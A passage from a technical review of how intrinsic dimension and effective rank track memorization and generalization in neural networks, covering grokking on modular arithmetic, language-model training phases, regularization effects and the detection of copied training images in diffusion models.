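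If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 1.2. Unlike LID, effective rank describes the whole cloud of representations and does not use neighbours.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went through three stages of further training. Effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Effective rank then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

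After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. This suggests that the fall in effective rank accompanied less varied answers as well as better ones, and neither of these changes is the opposite of memorization.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rise during ordinary fine-tuning reflects memorization of the example answers. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of a smaller model with different amounts of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining had lower loss on data like the fine-tuning set and higher loss on a related dataset. This suggests specialization, but it supports the memorization explanation only indirectly because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining rather than the amount of memorization.

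### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Most experiments on grokking use small tasks with an exact rule. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the divisor is 197, the answer for 155 and 88 is 46, because their sum is 243. There are 38,809 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them. It soon gets every training pair right while failing on nearly all the others. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs can climb to almost 100%.

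*Less is More* trained a two-layer transformer on between 10% and 50% of these pairs, with five random starts for each share. The mean local dimension on the training pairs rose over the first few thousand steps in every setting. It then dropped when the network had enough pairs to learn the rule. With 10% or 15% of the pairs, the network did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise.

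Training accuracy was nearly perfect in all of these runs, so it did not distinguish the two outcomes. Intrinsic dimension distinguished them without requiring held-out pairs, but it began to drop at about the same time as accuracy on held-out pairs began to improve. The drop therefore shows that grokking is under way but gives little advance warning.

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 small transformers on modular division and measured TwoNN dimension in the last layer on unseen pairs. The lowest dimension a network reached during training averaged 8.53 for the networks that grokked within 40,000 steps and 16.16 for those that did not.

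Some of this gap may come from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The 16 networks differed in the strength of weight decay, as well as in their share of training pairs. Stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and it also lowers dimension in networks that do not grok. The sudden drop within a single run is better evidence, because the weight decay stayed the same throughout the run.

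In some runs with few training pairs, Brown and colleagues saw dimension spike briefly just as accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve. Dimension fell below its earlier plateau only after the spike. A method like D2L, which treats a rise in dimension as the start of memorization, could begin to discount the labels just as the network starts to learn the rule.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, found a larger change in modular addition. Local dimension in their transformers rose to 20–25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 when the networks grokked. They also used persistent homology to look for loops in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers. A circle is a natural way to arrange these numbers because remainders wrap around, so 196 + 1 gives 0 when the divisor is 197. The lifetime of the longest-lasting loop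 rose from about 0.08 to 0.20–0.25 as the networks learned to generalize.

Tang and colleagues then shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformer still grokked and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, it fitted the training data but did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the relation between loops and test accuracy disappeared. They measured only persistence in this experiment, so it is unknown whether local dimension would also have dropped at 10% noise.

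The result may not extend to other tasks. On MNIST, whose digits have no natural circular order, the longest-lasting loop grew slowly and without a clear jump.

### Whether compression causes grokking

A fall in dimension might cause a network to generalize, or it might only follow from the new solution. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tested the first possibility by lowering the dimension deliberately. The measure in that study is the participation ratio,

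D = (Σ μ_i)² / Σ μ_i²

where μ_i is the variance of the representations in principal direction i. Four equal variances give D = 4, and variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give D = 1.7. Kazanskii let each network memorize the training data first, then added a penalty on the variance outside the leading 16 to 64 directions. The table shows the average number of training steps to grokking, in thousands, for the best setting in each case:

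| Task | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, penalty | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 362 | 7 | 66 | 33 |
| Modular division | 331 | 8 | 89 | 49 |
| Combining permutations | 300 | 13 | 73 | 49 |

The fully connected networks grokked up to 52 times as fast, and the transformers up to twice as fast. But too much compression could interfere with grokking. On modular addition, allowing eight directions or fewer made grokking slower and less predictable, and a very strong penalty could prevent it. The penalty worked best when it began after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. Grokking was slower when the penalty began at step 500 or 1,000, perhaps because the network had not yet formed useful representations.

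These experiments show that the penalty can make grokking happen earlier, but they do not establish that a change in dimension is the reason. A network can also reduce the penalty by making all its activations smaller, which leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

In the ordinary runs, the participation ratio in the deepest layer of the fully connected networks first fell below half its starting value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but grokking came only after 250,000 to 500,000. Someone who took this first large drop in dimension as a sign of generalization would have been early by hundreds of thousands of steps. Kazanskii's curves also show a second, sharp reorganization close to the time of grokking.

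Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, came to the opposite conclusion about cause. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, computed from singular values instead of variances, in networks trained on addition modulo 97. Their one-layer transformers fitted all the training pairs within 250 steps but took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The rank of one main weight matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after the networks reached 95%, however late that was, so this fall cannot have caused the jump in accuracy.

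The rank of this matrix fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in those that only memorized, so memorization alone came with some compression. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Brown and colleagues' two groups, because six of the seven networks that only memorized had weaker weight decay than those that grokked.

Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank directly, by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner matrices. Splitting a matrix changes how it trains even when the rank is unrestricted, so they compared each limited network with a split version at full rank. Limiting the main matrix to rank 32, 24 or 16 never made grokking happen earlier on average, even though the final solution needed no more than 13 directions. Limiting the embedding matrix prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

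The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Mehendale and Chopra restricted weights from the first step, while Kazanskii penalized activations after the network had memorized the data and found that penalizing them too early was harmful. Networks may need spare directions only until they find the rule. Applying both restrictions to the same network at the same times could test this.

The order of events also depends on which quantity is measured and on the architecture. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that the effective rank of the embedding matrix kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after grokking. In a transformer without layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, 87% of the fall had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding only layer normalization reduced this to 25%. The gap between a turning point and the jump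 in accuracy can therefore vary greatly between networks.

### Weight decay and dropout

In image classification experiments, Brown and colleagues measured how much regularization alone lowers dimension. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different strengths of weight decay and of dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. The stronger the regularization, the lower the dimension of the validation images in the last layer.

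Validation accuracy also improved up to a point, then fell while the last-layer dimension kept falling. Choosing the network with the lowest dimension would therefore mean choosing one with too much regularization.

Brown and colleagues looked to the early layers to explain why too much regularization is harmful. The highest dimension in each network, always found after the first block of layers, dropped quickly once regularization was stronger than the best setting. They suggest that an over-regularized network extracts too few features from the image in its early layers. The ratio of this peak to the last-layer dimension tracked validation accuracy, so a network that generalizes well seems to need a high-dimensional early representation as well as a low-dimensional final one. They acknowledge that errors in the estimator affect such comparisons between layers.

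Settings with no obvious connection to generalization can have a similar effect. Mehendale and Chopra continued training fully connected networks that had already reached 100% test accuracy, using different values of ε, a small constant that keeps the AdamW optimizer from dividing by numbers near zero. The effective rank of the first weight matrix was 115.1 at the start of this further training and ended at 117.8 with an ε of 10⁻⁶ and at 94.7 with an ε of 10⁻⁹. This measure describes weights, not representations, but the result shows that an optimizer detail can strongly affect a curve that one might interpret as learning.

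### Dimension while a language model is pretrained

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured TwoNN dimension at many points during pretraining in six models with between 560 million and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the layers, dimension rose sharply at first and declined later, while performance improved steadily throughout.

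A rise in dimension therefore did not indicate harm in these models. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found no correlation between the pattern and the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate increases.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues found a longer sequence in two other sets of checkpoints, from the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. Effective rank collapsed during the warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. The initial fall and rise have the same shape that Ma and colleagues saw with noisy labels. Stopping training when the rank began to rise would have been far too early, since the earliest checkpoints produced repetitive text that ignored the context.

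The expansion coincided with a kind of memorization. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared each Pythia model's probabilities with those from a lookup method, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. The agreement peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on a factual quiz, TriviaQA, improved mostly during the later compression, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

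However, this differs from memorizing noisy labels. Most of the stretches the lookup method found were only a few tokens long. Short phrases recur in many documents, so a model that learns their frequencies is learning something its training examples share. A wrong label on a single photograph has no such support from other examples.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the three phases without any wrong labels in a much simpler model, a linear network with fewer dimensions than classes. They trained it with cross-entropy on classes of unequal frequency. The network first separated the common classes and became more confident about them, which raised the effective rank. When it later learned to separate the rare classes, it had to reuse directions that were already strong, and the rank fell. This final compression disappeared when the classes were equally common or when there were as many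 dimensions as classes. Language models meet both conditions for compression, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in the representation.

### Turning point, level or direction

The level of the curve is its least informative part. Truong compared two networks that differed slightly in how large their weights could grow. At the grokking step, their embeddings had almost the same effective rank, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first network's rank was still about 42 and the second's had fallen to 12. The first network had generalized only partly, but the two early values gave no sign of the difference. In the fully connected networks that did generalize, the value at grokking was three to five times the final one.

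For modular addition, the TwoNN estimator itself can fail. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, point out that an exact solution arranges the numbers with perfect regularity, like the hours on a clock face. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is 1 and the estimate is undefined. A little noise makes the estimate finite but not meaningful. By the median shortcut, a ratio of 1.01 gives about 70 dimensions and a ratio of 1.001 gives about 690, so a more regular arrangement gets a higher estimate. In one trained network with perfect test accuracy, Kam and colleagues obtained an estimate of 68 for embeddings with only 64 coordinates.

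The grokking studies that use TwoNN mostly measure hidden states for a random sample of inputs, which breaks up this regularity, so their estimates are not meaningless in the same way. Still, a final value of 5 rather than 8 is only weak evidence of a lower intrinsic dimension.

The level of intrinsic dimension is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing ways of using a language model. Janapati and Ji compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples and the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuned models had a dimension close to that of untuned models given no examples, while untuned models given five or more examples had a higher one. Yet fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy. On a set of film reviews, average accuracy was 68.5% with no examples, 83.2% with ten and 94.4% after fine-tuning.

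*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) found a more regular pattern in the late layers alone, where dimension was lower when the representations clustered more clearly by the answer the model was about to give. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate Llama models tended to have a lower last-layer dimension, but described dimension as only a weak proxy for generalization.

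There is a theoretical reason to expect some relation, because a sample represents a low-dimensional set more faithfully than a high-dimensional one. As a rule of thumb, halving the typical distance from a new point to its nearest training point takes 2^d times as many points in d dimensions, which is 32 times as many in five dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses the advantage of low dimension to bound the gap between training and test error. But the bound also depends on how strongly the later layers can stretch distances, so two networks with the same dimension in an intermediate layer can have very different bounds. This is a reason for the relation to be weak. The dimension matters most in the final layer, because no later layers can stretch its distances.

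A turning point in intrinsic dimension is more informative than a single value because it is relative to the same network's earlier values. It shows that something in the training has changed, but not what, since the same upward turn occurred when the emotion classifier began to overfit and when language models began to learn common phrases. Its timing can also depend on the layer, the normalization and the measure.

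The curve's direction is its most useful feature when something else is known about the run. If training accuracy is already perfect, a large and lasting fall cannot come from fitting more of the training examples, and in modular arithmetic it usually accompanied generalization. A small fall is weaker evidence of generalization, because networks that only memorize also compress somewhat. A rise is harder to interpret. Memorization is the most likely explanation when many labels are known to be wrong, but if the labels are correct, a rise is a reason to test the network on held-out examples before deciding whether to stop training.

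## Diffusion models: memorized images have lower dimension

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Such a model has memorized a training image if it generates a copy of it, so memorization here concerns the image, not its label. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) argue that memorized images have an unusually low dimension, whereas a detector based on rising LID would look for the opposite.

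### The manifold memorization hypothesis

The images a model can generate form a surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The LID of an image on this surface is the number of independent ways it can change slightly and still be an image the model would generate. A portrait might allow changes in expression, pose and lighting. If the model can only reproduce one exact portrait, nothing can change and the LID is zero.

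Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, also makes partial copies, sometimes repeating the layout of a training image with different colours or textures. The LID is then above zero but still too low. Searching for copies by pixel distance can miss these cases, because recolouring a large area makes the distance from the original large.

Ross and colleagues compare the model's dimension at an image with the dimension of the true data there. If the model's dimension is lower, they call the result overfitting-driven memorization, because the model has failed to learn some of the ways real images vary. If the true dimension is itself low, a model can copy training images without making any error, and they call this data-driven memorization. For example, the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" names a single picture, so the images that match it vary little.

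Memorization caused by duplicates in the training set is also data-driven. Independent draws from a smooth distribution never give exactly the same image twice. If duplicates occur, the distribution must give a single image positive probability, and the distribution's true dimension at that image is zero. A model that generalizes better would still reproduce the image, so the remedy is to remove the duplicates.

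Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, don't count all of this as memorization. They exclude cases like a prompt asking for a black background, which leaves the background pixels no freedom to vary although the model hasn't copied them from any particular image. They still count copies caused by duplicate training images.

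### One memorized point on a line

Suppose the true data lie evenly along a line from 0 to 100. A training set of 100 points happens to contain only one point between 48 and 52, at 50. The model generates this point in 1% of its samples and never generates anything else within 2 units of it.

| Distance from 50 | Share of true data within it | Share of generated points within it | Generated / true |
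|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1% | 50 |

When the radius grows tenfold, the share of true data within it also grows tenfold, so the true dimension is ln 10 / ln 10 = 1. The share of generated points stays the same, so their dimension is ln 1 / ln 10 = 0. Because the generated points have a lower dimension than the true data, this is overfitting-driven memorization. If 1% of the true data had been exactly at 50, the true dimension there would also have been 0, and the memorization would have been data-driven.

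The last column grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Ross and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model's dimension at a training point is below the true one, provided that the densities are continuous and positive. Close to the point, the ratio grows at least as fast as

(1/r)^(true dimension − model dimension)

up to a constant. Given enough samples, such a model will almost certainly generate points that are far closer to the training point than the true distribution would explain.

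The point at 50 is vulnerable to memorization because it has no close neighbours. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain this with an idealized model that fits its training set perfectly. At each noise level, the model places a bell-shaped bump of probability on every training point. It can generate points in between where the bumps overlap, but it can only return to the training point if a bump is isolated. When they trained diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10, the models copied isolated training images most often. With more training data, copying disappeared first in the dense regions.

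### From a circle to Stable Diffusion

The estimators for diffusion models use the score, the direction in which the model's probability density rises fastest, instead of distances between neighbours. Near the surface of possible images, the score points back toward the surface, along directions in which the image is not free to vary. One method adds noise to an image thousands of times, records the score each time and counts how many independent directions the scores cover. Subtracting this count from the number of pixel values gives the LID. A faster method, FLIPD, calculates the LID from how the density changes as the amount of noise changes.

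In their simplest experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points in the plane, most from a circle and the rest at its centre. One point on the circle happened to be isolated, and the model produced near-exact copies of it with an estimated LID of about 0, although a circle has dimension 1. The model also reproduced the centre, where the true dimension is 0, so it showed both types of memorization.

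For CIFAR-10, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and another 50,000 with StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into an image in one step. They searched for the training images closest to the generated ones and sorted several hundred candidates by eye into exact copies, partial copies and new images. Memorized images generally had lower LID than the others for both models, but the ranges overlapped.

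They estimated the true dimension by applying local PCA to the training images. It was much lower around images that the models had copied exactly, so these copies seem to be data-driven. It was about the same around partially copied images as around images that were not copied. Among the StyleGAN2-ADA images, however, partial copies had lower LID than new images, which suggests overfitting.

The final test used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 86 training images that earlier work had shown it to copy. Ross and colleagues compared these with 4,251 images from three other collections. The memorized images tended to have lower LID, even when LID was estimated without captions. An existing method that measures how strongly the caption changes the score separated the groups better, but it requires the caption. No estimator of the true dimension could handle images of this size, so the test can't distinguish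 overfitting from low-dimensional data.

Raising the LID does not reliably fix memorization. When Ross and colleagues adjusted prompts to increase the LID, the images became less like the training data but were often filled with chaotic textures.

### Simple images also have low dimension

An image of a plane against a clear sky has few details that can vary, so it can have low LID without being a copy. Simple images are also more likely to be memorized, which makes it harder to tell whether low LID reflects simplicity or memorization. Ross and colleagues measured simplicity by an image's compressed PNG size. Dividing LID by this size slightly improved the separation on CIFAR-10. In the Stable Diffusion test, one comparison collection had simpler images than the memorized set but higher LID, so simplicity cannot explain that result.

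Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, controlled for simplicity more directly, with a new estimator based on curvature. Along the surface of possible images, the log-density changes gently. Away from the surface it drops steeply, and with noise of variance σ² the curvature in those directions is about 1/σ². The estimator converts the curvature λ in each direction into a number between 0 and 1,

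f(λ) = 1 / [1 + (|λ|/κ)⁴], with κ = 0.1/σ²

and adds these up. A steep direction has a λ/κ of about 10 and contributes only 0.0001, while a nearly flat one contributes almost 1. Even 3,000 steep directions add just 0.3 to the estimated LID.

FLIPD adds up the curvatures themselves, so small errors in thousands of steep directions can swamp the result. Osada compared FLIPD with the new estimator on artificial data with 3,072 coordinates and a true dimension of 900. On a flat surface, FLIPD had an average error of 7.8 and the new estimator 11.5. On a curved surface, the errors were 782.5 and 18.8. FLIPD can also return negative dimensions. The Stable Diffusion results are therefore better evidence for how the images rank by dimension than for their actual dimensions.

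Osada then generated 200,000 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and identified 126 copies by a similarity search and visual inspection. The comparison images had PNG sizes close to the average of the copies. LID separated the copies from the comparison images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.87%. Simplicity, as measured by PNG size, cannot account for such a clear separation.

The test is limited to one model and 126 copies, and Osada gives no scores for older estimators on the same images. PNG size also doesn't indicate whether a training image had duplicates, so the copies could be of either type. Copies are rare in practice, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 images would raise about 2,000 false alarms, far more than the 126 copies.

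Kim and Lee corrected for image simplicity by subtracting the curvature of a less closely fitted model, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version of it. They tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, using 500 memorized prompts for one and 219 for the other. Average curvature alone detected memorization with an AUC of 0.861 and 0.775, respectively. Subtraction raised the AUC to between 0.989 and 0.997. Curvature shared with the less closely fitted model probably comes from the data, whereas the excess suggests overfitting. This fits the hypothesis, which compares the model's dimension with the dimension that the data should have.

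They also show that two images can have the same LID even if the model has copied much more of one than the other. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, an LID of 64 could mean that the whole image varies a little, or that one patch of 8 by 8 pixels varies freely while every other pixel matches a training image.

### Losing directions one group at a time

In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) found that a diffusion model's dimension declines gradually when it has too few training images, though in principle it could drop abruptly from its full value to zero. They used models trained on subsets of five image collections, ranging from two images to the full collection. The estimated dimension was stable with about 10,000 training images or more, fell smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below that.

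With a moderate number of training images, many generated images looked foggy and washed out, though faces did not. With very few training images, the generated images were sharp again because they were copies. Achilli and colleagues estimated dimension around one fixed point in pixel space, so their curves describe the model's overall state and do not identify individual copies.

In a smaller experiment, the directions with the most variance disappeared first. The data had 30 coordinates but varied in only seven directions, two with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 0.3. With plenty of data, the network recovered all seven. With less data, it recovered all seven at moderate noise but lost the two high-variance directions at lower noise. An intuitive reason is that the same number of training points lie farther apart along a wide direction, so as the noise decreases, it stops covering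 the gaps between them sooner. In images, this would mean that large-scale features stop varying before fine details do.

These experiments varied the amount of data, not the length of training. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) followed a model during training on 4,096 photographs of faces. As the model memorized more of them, its curvature at low noise became more evenly spread over the possible directions. This would be expected if dimension was falling, because the density around an isolated copy drops steeply in every direction. The paper reports the change as a rise in the curvature's effective rank. Effective rank counts steep directions, while LID counts flat ones, so a high rank here goes with a low dimension.

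### Why the sign is opposite in classifiers

LID rises on average when classifiers memorize noisy labels, but it is lower at the images that diffusion models memorize. These results are compatible because the classifier estimates describe the hidden activations of many different inputs, while the diffusion estimates describe the images that the model would generate.

In the example of the line, the LID at the isolated point 50 depends heavily on whether it is measured among the training data or the model's output. Suppose that the four nearest training points are at distances of 2.1, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9. The nearest-neighbour formula then gives an LID of 6.0, because the point is in a gap. Among the points that the model generates, the LID at 50 is zero.

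If the migration explanation is right, a cat photograph mislabeled "ship" is in the first situation. Its neighbours in the LID estimate are still other images with their own representations, and it may be about equally far from many of them. A diffusion model can leave the space around a memorized image empty, rather than fitting the image in among others, and return to that image every time.

The two kinds of network also memorize different things. A classifier only has to attach the right label to an image, and it can use extra directions to tell that image from similar ones. A diffusion model has to reproduce the image, so every direction in which its output can still vary makes the copy less exact.

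Memorization therefore does not always mean high dimension. This is true even in classifiers, where Stephenson and colleagues found that clouds of examples with memorized labels shrink in the late layers. Monitoring the LID of a diffusion model's output for a rise, as D2L does with a classifier, would miss the copying. Low dimension is proof of memorization only if the true data are known to vary more than the model's output does.
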